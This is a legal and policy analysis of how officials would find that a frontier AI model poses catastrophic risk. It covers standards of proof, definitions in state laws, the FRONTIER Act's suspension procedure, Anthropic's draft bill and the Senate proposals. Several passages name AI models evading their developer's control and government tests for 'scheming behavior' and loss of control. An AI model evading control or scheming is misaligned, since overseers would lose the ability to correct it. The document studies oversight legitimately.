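# Standards of proof and expertise for official findings that an AI model poses catastrophic risk

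## What an official finding of danger is and how proof is measured

A finding is a formal determination by an official or a court that certain facts exist, to which the law attaches a power or a duty. For example, a health inspector who finds contamination may close a restaurant, and a judge who finds that a psychiatric patient is dangerous may order the patient's detention. In 2026, members of Congress introduced bills that would let a government official suspend or restrict an AI model after finding that it threatens to kill or injure many people, or to destroy property on a very large scale.

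An official in that position has to decide on incomplete evidence. Tests might show that a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen but leave it unclear whether anyone will ask for that advice, whether the developer's safeguards will block the request, and whether the advice would help someone who has no laboratory. Better evidence may not arrive until a disaster happens. But a suspension does harm immediately, because the developer loses revenue and the hospitals, software firms and scientists who built their work on the model lose a tool. If the suspicion proves wrong, the official will also find it harder to persuade people next time. The law therefore has to settle what the official must be sure of, and how sure.

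### What a finding is not

Legislatures use the word "finding" more loosely. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models (in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), opens with what the Legislature "finds and declares", including that there is concern that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. Such statements explain why the Legislature acted, but they do not refer to any particular model or give anyone power over one.

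A fixed threshold is not a finding either. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). A company that trains one takes on legal duties automatically. Nobody has to judge whether the model is dangerous, because the developer can count the operations. The count is a rough proxy for danger, and the California Legislature conceded in the same opening list that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk.

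Developers also assess their own models. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company's conclusion that its model has crossed a threshold can therefore have legal effects, even though the company is judging its own product by criteria it wrote.

Finally, a general rule binds a whole class of developers or models. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would have a state office write minimum standards for every large developer's framework to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would need a view about AI risk in general, but it could write the standards without deciding that any one model is dangerous.

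### The parts of a finding

Suppose an official suspects that a newly released model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. The official starts with the statute's definition of danger, since a model can be alarming without meeting it. Under the American definitions, for example, help that the amateur could have copied from a textbook does not count. The official then considers the evidence, which might include test results, the developer's internal documents, incident reports and the opinions of chemists.

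One side also carries the burden of proof, meaning that it must prove its point and loses if the evidence falls short. When the evidence is evenly divided, the model stays in use if the official has to prove it dangerous, but must come out of use if the developer has to prove it safe. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be.

The decision-maker need not be the person who raised the suspicion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the Secretary of Commerce make the finding. The AI company Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that the draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to order the suspension.

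The standard of proof, which binds whoever decides first, is often confused with the standard of review, which governs how closely a court examines that decision afterwards. Under arbitrary and capricious review, which the FRONTIER Act would apply to final orders, a judge asks whether the official considered the relevant matters and gave a rational explanation, not whether she would have reached the same conclusion. She may therefore have to uphold a suspension even if she thinks the model is probably safe. A demanding standard of proof can thus protect a developer less than it seems to if this limited review is the only outside check on the official's confidence.

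### The ladder of standards

American law has a handful of standard phrases for how convinced a decision-maker must be. Lawyers and teachers often attach percentages to them.

| Standard | What the decision-maker must conclude | Typical use | Percentage often attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts, more than a hunch, point that way | A brief police stop | 20–30% |
| Probable cause | There is a fair probability | An arrest or a search warrant | 40–50% |
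| Preponderance of the evidence | The fact is more likely true than not | Most civil lawsuits | Above 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | Commitment to a psychiatric hospital | 70–80% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | A criminal conviction | 90% or more |

Only the figure for preponderance follows from the words of the standard. The others are conventions and vary between writers. Courts mostly decline to use figures. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) the US Supreme Court described probable cause as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

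Judges have a reason besides dislike of arithmetic to resist treating a standard of proof as a number. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and no tickets to show who they were. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, which meets the preponderance standard if that standard means a probability above 50%. Yet most people think it wrong to hold a spectator liable on that basis, because none of the evidence is about that particular spectator. An official would face the same problem in arguing that a model is dangerous because most models above a certain size have failed some safety test and this one is that large. The statistic may justify a general rule for large models, but it is weak support for a finding about one of them.

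Drafters do not always choose an established standard of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That phrase has no settled place among the standards of proof, although the same bill uses an established one, clear and convincing evidence, for an injured person who sues a safety assessor licensed under it.

### Probability of harm and confidence in it

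A finding of danger involves two percentages. The first is the probability of harm, which is how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe. The legal definition of the danger sets how high this probability must be. The second is the decision-maker's confidence that the probability of harm is that high. The standard of proof applies only to this confidence.

In symbols, let *p* be the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, *t* the level of probability at which the law treats a model as dangerous, and *s* the confidence that the standard of proof demands. The decision-maker may make the finding when

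P(*p* ≥ *t*, given the evidence) > *s*.

Suppose an official is 60% sure that a model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and otherwise thinks the risk negligible. If the law requires a 2% risk, the official may make the finding on a preponderance of the evidence, since 60% is more than half, but not if the law requires clear and convincing evidence. If the law instead requires that catastrophe be likely, the official may not make the finding under either standard, because the official gives no credence to a risk near 50%.

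An official can sensibly assign a probability to a probability because the two figures usually concern different things. The official's confidence depends on matters that someone could investigate: whether the model gives the dangerous advice, whether users can get round the safeguards, and who has access. The remaining chance of harm, *p*, depends on what people will do with the model later, which no test today can reveal. More testing should therefore raise or lower the official's confidence, but *p* may stay small however good the tests become.

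Confusing the level of risk a law requires with the level of proof it requires leads both developers and officials to make bad arguments. If a law requires only a 2% risk, a developer can't rebut a finding by arguing that catastrophe is improbable. Nor can an official satisfy a law that requires a grave risk by being quite certain that a model carries *some* risk.

The two figures also have to be kept separate, because their product doesn't determine whether a model meets the test. The official in the example has an overall estimate of 1.2% (60% of 2%). Suppose a colleague is 10% sure that another model carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise thinks it harmless. Her overall estimate is 5%, about four times higher. Yet under a law that requires a 2% risk and a preponderance of the evidence, only the first model meets the test, because she is only 10% sure that the second model's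 risk reaches 2%. A law in this form makes it easier to reach a finding on well-understood moderate dangers than on poorly understood extreme ones, and a legislature that wants the opposite has to write the test differently.

### The American definition of catastrophic risk

The American texts largely agree about the danger. SB 53, New York's amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, share one definition almost word for word. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which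 the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it.

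The FRONTIER Act keeps the same structure but changes the item on weapons. It adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available", which changes the test from how expert the help is to whether it is already publicly available. Anthropic's draft also uses the figures 50 people and $1 billion, according to The News International.

These numbers measure how bad the harm would be, but the definition gives no number for how probable it must be. "Foreseeable" in negligence law means roughly that a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm, which can include rare events such as lightning on a golf course. "Material" could mean several things. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court judged the materiality of an uncertain event by weighing its probability against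 its size. If courts applied that reading to AI, even a small chance of mass death might be material, but the definition doesn't require them to do so. "Materially contribute" doesn't specify how large a part the model must play, for example whether solving one step in ten of a weapons project is enough if the culprits solve the rest. The exclusion for combined software repeats the phrase without clarifying it.

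The definition also does not specify a time period. A model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year has a nearly 10% chance of causing one over five years, and the text does not settle which figure an official should use.

Akerman, an American law firm, analysed SB 315 before the governor signed it and identified other undefined terms in it, including "single incident", "meaningful human oversight" and "evading the control". The firm still expected a constitutional challenge for vagueness to struggle, since civil regulatory statutes often use general terms that agencies and courts later interpret. That reasoning is fair for a disclosure statute, but the same terms would matter far more in a statute that lets an official suspend a model. Two officials might agree, with 95% confidence, that a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 50 people, but disagree about whether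 that risk is "material". Neither more evidence nor a higher standard of proof would resolve this, because they disagree about what the law means.

### What the state laws let officials decide

In practice, states have so far used their definitions to set duties for developers rather than to make official findings of danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, with a comprehensive frontier AI statute on the same template. All three statutes require large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents.

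| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
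| Express power to find a particular model dangerous and suspend it | None | None | None |

A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. Akerman similarly wrote that Illinois's SB 315 does not, on its face, empower the state to say which models are good or bad. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the statute, so a developer with a dangerous model could pass the audit.

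Where these laws set a standard of belief, they mostly apply it to private parties. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once a developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, which is a low standard. Illinois also protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk endangers public safety, if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it does.

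A court might still have to judge a model's danger indirectly. All three states forbid a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If an attorney general sued a company for calling a model safe, the judge would almost certainly have to consider how safe it was. But in New York and Illinois, a violation leads to a civil penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and the model stays in use. The two states do bar a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so a developer can meet the requirement whatever its model can do.

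New York's law leaves the most room for expansion through rulemaking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts the state's broad power to make rules "as needed" with California's law, which gives its agency no comparable authority. But New York's power is limited to implementing an act about disclosure and reporting, so it is hard to read it as authorizing the suspension of a particular model. An earlier version of the act, from the New York State Senate, required developers to describe tests for an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", also without a numerical threshold. The legislature repealed that version.

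States have moved away from stronger measures. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this requirement. European Union regulators, by contrast, can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, the Union's term for large-scale danger from general-purpose AI.

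In the United States, the proposals to give the government power over individual AI models are federal. Besides the FRONTIER Act, Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system. Both were still bills in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

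## How proposed American laws would find an imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act describes more fully than any other federal proposal how an official would make a finding about one model. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had spent months negotiating an earlier discussion draft. LawAI, an AI law think tank, says the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led Trahan to support it.

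Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model if the Secretary finds that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". So the Secretary could act against a model that is still in training, or one that only the company's own engineers use. An order could also be narrow, such as one that stops a model from answering virology questions for anonymous users but leaves every other use alone.

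### The verifier's referral

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. The requirement would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it determined that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. If it determined that a model's safeguards fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

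The verifier and the Secretary apply different tests, so a referral does not settle the Secretary's finding. The verifier asks whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary's finding does not consider benefits. Suppose a model greatly speeds up vaccine research but also creates a material risk that someone will use it to make a weapon. A verifier who judges that the benefits outweigh the risk need not refer the model, but the Secretary could still suspend it.

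The Secretary could also decline to act on a referral, or act without one. The Commerce Department would have evidence besides referrals. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it has happened. Large developers would also send a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for instance to reproduce a verifier's results.

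This other evidence would matter most when the law was new. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. Section 8 has no such delay, so the first emergency orders could come before any licensed verifier had examined a model. Smaller developers would never have to hire a verifier.

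Verifiers would have mixed incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and proposed an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems early. But the developer chooses and hires the verifier, and a verifier that refers models readily may struggle to find clients. The bill leaves Commerce to write conflict-of-interest rules to address this.

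### The provisional order

Under the bill, the Secretary could stop a model before completing the finding, by issuing a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not specify how much evidence this determination needs. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the risk leaves no time for it. In that case, the developer promptly gets its chance to fix the problem after the order arrives.

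The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary appoints, on both the preliminary determination and the later finding. The Secretary can act without the Under Secretary's agreement. If the Under Secretary objected that the evidence was weak, the Secretary would not have to record or answer the objection in the written finding. The developer might never learn of the objection, because the Secretary must hand over only the information "on which the Secretary relied".

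A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It must describe the acts or circumstances that create the risk, the criteria for lifting the order, and any corrective action that would remove the imminent risk. The criteria may be the most useful part to a developer, which can design its tests around them. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets those criteria, and must also rescind it, wholly or in part, to the extent that the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it.

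Unless an order says otherwise, it also covers altered copies of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed versions, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without this rule, a developer could make a small change and relaunch the model. But the evidence about the original may not apply to the other models covered. A small model trained on a large model's answers to billing queries probably can't help anyone make a nerve agent, yet the order would cover it until the Secretary exempted it.

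### What "imminent" adds

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Because "present" describes the risk, a risk can count as imminent even if the disaster itself is far off.

A model might give amateurs real help with a pathogen that would take three years to produce. No attack could come soon, but the risk of one arguably exists today. If so, the Secretary could call the risk imminent. On this reading, almost every catastrophic risk from a model in use is imminent, and the word hardly limits the Secretary's power.

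A developer would argue for a narrower reading. The bill lets the Secretary skip advance notice only where the "imminence" of the risk rules it out, which suggests that imminence depends at least partly on how soon harm might come. The argument is reasonable, but courts usually follow a statute's own definition even where it differs from ordinary usage. If Congress wants the emergency power to cover only disasters that could happen within, say, six months, it would be safer to write that into the definition.

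### What "adequate evidence" might require

A developer that receives a provisional order has ten days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must then disclose the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence" for it, a phrase the bill does not define.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines "adequate evidence" as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission has occurred. An agency may suspend a company from government contracts on this evidence, but debarment, a longer exclusion, generally requires a preponderance of the evidence. A court could borrow this definition of adequate evidence for the FRONTIER Act, because both laws deal with temporary suspensions imposed before full proof is available. The Secretary would then have a fairly light burden, below "more likely than not". However, the bill doesn't refer to the contracting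 rules. The definition also fits awkwardly, because it concerns whether a contractor did something, such as submitting a false invoice, whereas the Secretary has to judge what a model might contribute to in future.

Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person, or the family of someone who died, would have to prove both the misconduct and the causation by clear and convincing evidence. That is a much higher standard than the Secretary would have to meet to defend an order against the model.

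Some difference is reasonable because the Secretary acts before anyone is hurt and imposes a temporary restriction, while the family sues afterwards for money from an organization that might refuse the work if it faced ordinary liability. But the drafters could still have named an established standard for the Secretary, at whatever level they preferred.

The burden on the Secretary is further limited because the Secretary also decides whether it has been met. The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, and although a hearing officer may conduct it, the Secretary designates that officer and makes the final determination. A developer that expects to lose may still want the hearing, because it can use the disclosed evidence in court later.

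The other limit is that the hearing concerns only the provisional order. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives its factual basis and principal reasons, but section 8 sets no standard of proof for that finding. If the developer never applies for a hearing, the Secretary can go from the preliminary determination to a final order without having to show at any hearing that the evidence is adequate.

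### The technical assessment

If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, the Secretary must apply them to the model and attach the resulting technical assessment to the written finding. For example, if the department had published a procedure for measuring how much a model helps with weapons work, the Secretary would have to use it before making a finding about that risk.

Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods. The duty to prepare an assessment applies only if the Secretary has published them, and publishing a careful procedure creates extra work and gives the developer something specific to challenge. The Secretary therefore has an incentive to leave the methods unspecified. Congress could remove this incentive by setting a date for publishing methods, or by requiring some kind of technical assessment in every case and letting the Secretary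 explain which methods were available.

A provisional order does not require a technical assessment, even if published methods exist. This makes sense in an emergency because testing takes time, but it also means that a developer could reach its hearing, several weeks into a suspension, before the department has run its own tests.

### The timetable

The clock starts when the developer receives the provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most. It lapses earlier if the Secretary issues a final order, or seven days after the Secretary decides the developer's hearing application. Suppose both sides use all the time they have:

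| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, and the suspension begins |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing on the last permitted day |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the application, 30 days after receiving it |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if the Secretary has not issued a final order |
| About 135 | A final order issued just before day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

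The Secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing application is decided, and can issue one only while the provisional order remains in effect. That leaves about five days. More generally, if the developer applies on day *a* and the Secretary takes *d* days to decide, the number of days left for a final order is

min(7, 45 − *a* − *d*).

A quick decision therefore helps only a little, because the seven-day limit then applies. If the developer doesn't apply for a hearing, the Secretary has about 35 days to issue the final order, from the end of the application period to day 45. A request for a hearing cuts this to a week or less.

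A Secretary who missed the deadline could not issue a final order after the provisional one lapsed, and could issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity only if the facts were materially different. A real danger might then go unrestricted because officials took 46 days to finish their work. The drafters presumably wanted to stop a Secretary from keeping a model offline through repeated temporary orders. But a department short of technical staff might write its finding before the hearing and treat the hearing as a formality, since five days is very little time to rethink a conclusion.

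The Secretary can gain time by investigating before serving the order. A verifier's referral doesn't start the 45 days, so the department could first spend weeks testing the model and drafting the finding. But this works only when the order can safely be delayed, which it can't be in the hardest cases.

### The final order and its renewal

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding each time based on the current facts. Emergency restrictions often persist because nobody has to review them, and this requirement guards against that. If the developer has added a working safeguard since the first order, the old evidence should no longer be enough to renew the order.

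The bill does not provide another hearing at renewal. A developer can instead apply for rescission, which the Secretary must grant or deny within 14 days, or sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would apply the arbitrary and capricious standard. Until there is a final order, courts may review the provisional order only to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. The model could therefore be out of use for 45 days before any judge considered whether the evidence supported the suspension.

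### The exclusivity clause

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off its Fable 5 model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded from the episode that the United States had no clear, public process for restricting access to a private company's model. The FRONTIER Act would also make Section 8 the only way any federal agency or official, including the President, could limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Action taken any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

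The phrase "on the ground that" determines how much this protects a developer. An agency that restricts a model to keep it from a foreign army, or to enforce an unrelated safety law, is acting on another ground and could use its existing powers. The clause does cover actions that rest "in substantial part" on imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the agency's stated reason conceals its real one, but would need evidence of what officials were thinking. Oddly, an agency that believes a risk is imminent must use section 8, with its deadlines and hearing, while one that claims only a distant risk may be free to act under another statute.

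### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

Under Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, dated 29 September 2026, a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would form its own view of the risk before going to the judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. A Politico report made the draft public, and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, described it in November as "an early, private draft".

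The draft gives outside evaluators a similar role. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier determines that the danger exists. Under the draft, then, an evaluator that discovered something alarming in the second week of a two-month assessment could wait until the assessment was over to report it.

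The danger is also narrower in the press accounts, where the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. That leaves out the other weapons on the FRONTIER Act's list, and the crimes other than cyberattacks that an unsupervised model might commit.

The draft is private, and the accounts by CNA, Business Today and Baker Botts do not report what the judge would have to find, what standard of proof would apply, or how long a suspension could last. If the draft sets no standard of proof, the judge would probably apply the normal civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence. Commerce might also ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. Judges deciding whether to grant one normally consider whether the government is likely to win, whether irreparable harm will occur without the order, how the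 order would affect each side, and the public interest.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a harmless model may be suspended for weeks before a court looks at the evidence. Requiring a court order first would prevent this, but a dangerous model would stay in use while the lawyers argued. Which mistake is worse depends on the case, but a normal lawsuit is too slow when a model is actively helping someone attack a power grid.

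Anthropic had anticipated this problem in its policy framework of June 2026. It suggested that, where a catastrophic risk was imminent, the law could allow provisional remedies that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld them, or could fast-track the lawsuit (Anthropic, 2026). The published descriptions of the later draft don't indicate whether it includes either option.

### Acting only on someone else's assessment

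The framework also contains a more unusual idea about who should find the danger. It sets out options for an agency with power to block unsafe models, and one of them is that the agency "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk". The agency could act only on a violation from a fixed list:

- the developer did not complete and publish the required safety documents or independent evaluation;
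- the evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the company's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

For the last item, the agency would need to prove only that the developer or an evaluator had reached that conclusion, which it could do by producing the report. Someone with access to the model would already have answered the technical question. This would make it much harder for a political appointee to invent a danger in order to punish a company.

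It would also leave the government unable to overrule a mistaken evaluator. Suppose federal scientists test a model and find that it gives usable instructions for a pathogen, but a qualified evaluator with full access has concluded that the safeguards are good enough. The agency could not act on its scientists' result, however strong. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may seek out the most generous evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. It also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations. An agency with that ability might supply the required assessment itself, which would make the restriction much weaker.

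The first three violations have a different advantage, since they don't require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous. A company that denied its evaluator access could be banned from deploying further models until it cooperated. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that withholds information faces fines, but the missing evidence makes the Secretary's finding harder to support. Anthropic's approach would make the developer bear the consequences of missing evidence, which seems right because the developer can usually supply it.

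The AEGIS draft appears to adopt the framework's option of going to court, but perhaps not its bar on the agency making its own assessment. CNA reports that Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model "after determining risk", which suggests the department would assess the risk itself. The framework presents its options as a menu, so the draft could adopt one without the other.

### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

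CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's shorter list of dangers and its requirement for a judge's order both support calling it weaker. However, people would probably trust a finding more if it had survived a hearing before an independent judge than if only the Secretary had reviewed it. Whether the draft is weaker in practice depends a good deal on how quickly the judge could act and how much proof the judge would demand.

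PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model could pose a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage and still fall below the billion-dollar threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, so this criticism doesn't favour one federal proposal over the other.

The News International reports a simpler objection, that a company the law would regulate wrote the rules. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft follows its published framework and called the policies "sensible". In the company's defense, the draft would also impose testing, disclosure and outside evaluation on Anthropic itself. Still, Anthropic had lost access to two of its own models under the June export restrictions, and it has an interest in making the next shutdown harder.

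In September, before Politico reported on the draft, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and organizations including Encode AI, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Senate leaders to require independent audits and to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). An evaluator's report would meet part of that request. A rule that prevents officials from acting on their own assessment of risk is less consistent with it, because it gives the decisive judgment to evaluators whom the companies hire.

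### Proposals that put the developer to the proof

Two other Senate efforts would require developers to provide evidence about their models before the government has to prove anything. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the tests, some of them classified, would examine the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure or "scheming behavior".

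A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). To impose the fine, the government would have to prove that the developer had not complied, but not that the model was dangerous. The programme's stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for later decisions about oversight, according to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki. Findings of danger would thus do more to inform future legislation than to determine what happens to individual models.

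Reason reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The article describes the programme as testing and approval before deployment, which would support his claim. Biometric Update describes a weaker requirement, that developers comply with the programme. A company could comply fully even if its test results were alarming. Even so, the Energy Department could delay a release for a long time by repeatedly asking for more information, without ever finding a risk. Hawley responds that Congress and the public need testing to be better informed. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works to prevent extinction from AI, likewise praises the bill for helping the government follow a fast-moving technology.

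The other effort comes from Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar. In September 2026 they were discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it was taking such steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

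This would change both the question and who answers it. A failure to take reasonable steps is usually easier to prove than a future catastrophe, because there are documents and witnesses. But it is an imperfect guide to which models need to be stopped, since a careful company might still produce a dangerous model and a careless one might produce a harmless model by luck. The negotiators seem to have recognized this. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that they also aimed to let the government block models it deems unsafe, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

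The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security. CNA notes that Commerce has the in-house AI safety researchers, so the decision would be made in a different department from many of the people best placed to test the model. Homeland Security might be better at judging whether anyone is planning an attack. An official there would need both kinds of knowledge, and would have to get much of the technical knowledge from Commerce or the developer.

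### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, perhaps to advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup mentions no change to the emergency orders or to "adequate evidence".

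The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had also not been enacted, according to a February 2026 copy of AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Anthropic's text was still a private draft in early November. The Senate negotiators had their own draft by mid-October, according to The News International. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to introduce them again. The bills would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September he said that existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which Business Standard took as a sign that he would not sign new rules.

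The table compares the FRONTIER Act as introduced with Anthropic's draft, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Senate negotiators' plans as of September.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Senate negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk from developing, deploying or internally using a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Deployment without complying with the testing programme | A model the government deems unsafe; a separate duty to take reasonable steps |
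| Decision-maker | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Energy Department runs the programme | Government, with a role for federal courts |
| Proof | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing; no stated standard for the final finding | No standard reported | Non-compliance; no proof of danger needed | Developer may have to show reasonable steps; standard for blocking a model unsettled |
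| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not reported | Fine for each day of non-compliance | Unsettled |
| Review | Federal court reviews final orders under the arbitrary and capricious standard | A judge decides from the outset | Not reported | Developer may challenge a block in federal court |

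## What American officials have done under existing powers

In 2026, without waiting for Congress to pass any of these bills, the Trump administration twice restricted Anthropic's products under older laws, one on exports and one on government purchasing. It also set up voluntary testing of new models before release. Neither law required an official to find a catastrophic risk, but officials still had to judge whether an AI product was dangerous. Both restrictions took effect before Anthropic could respond.

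### The June export-control order

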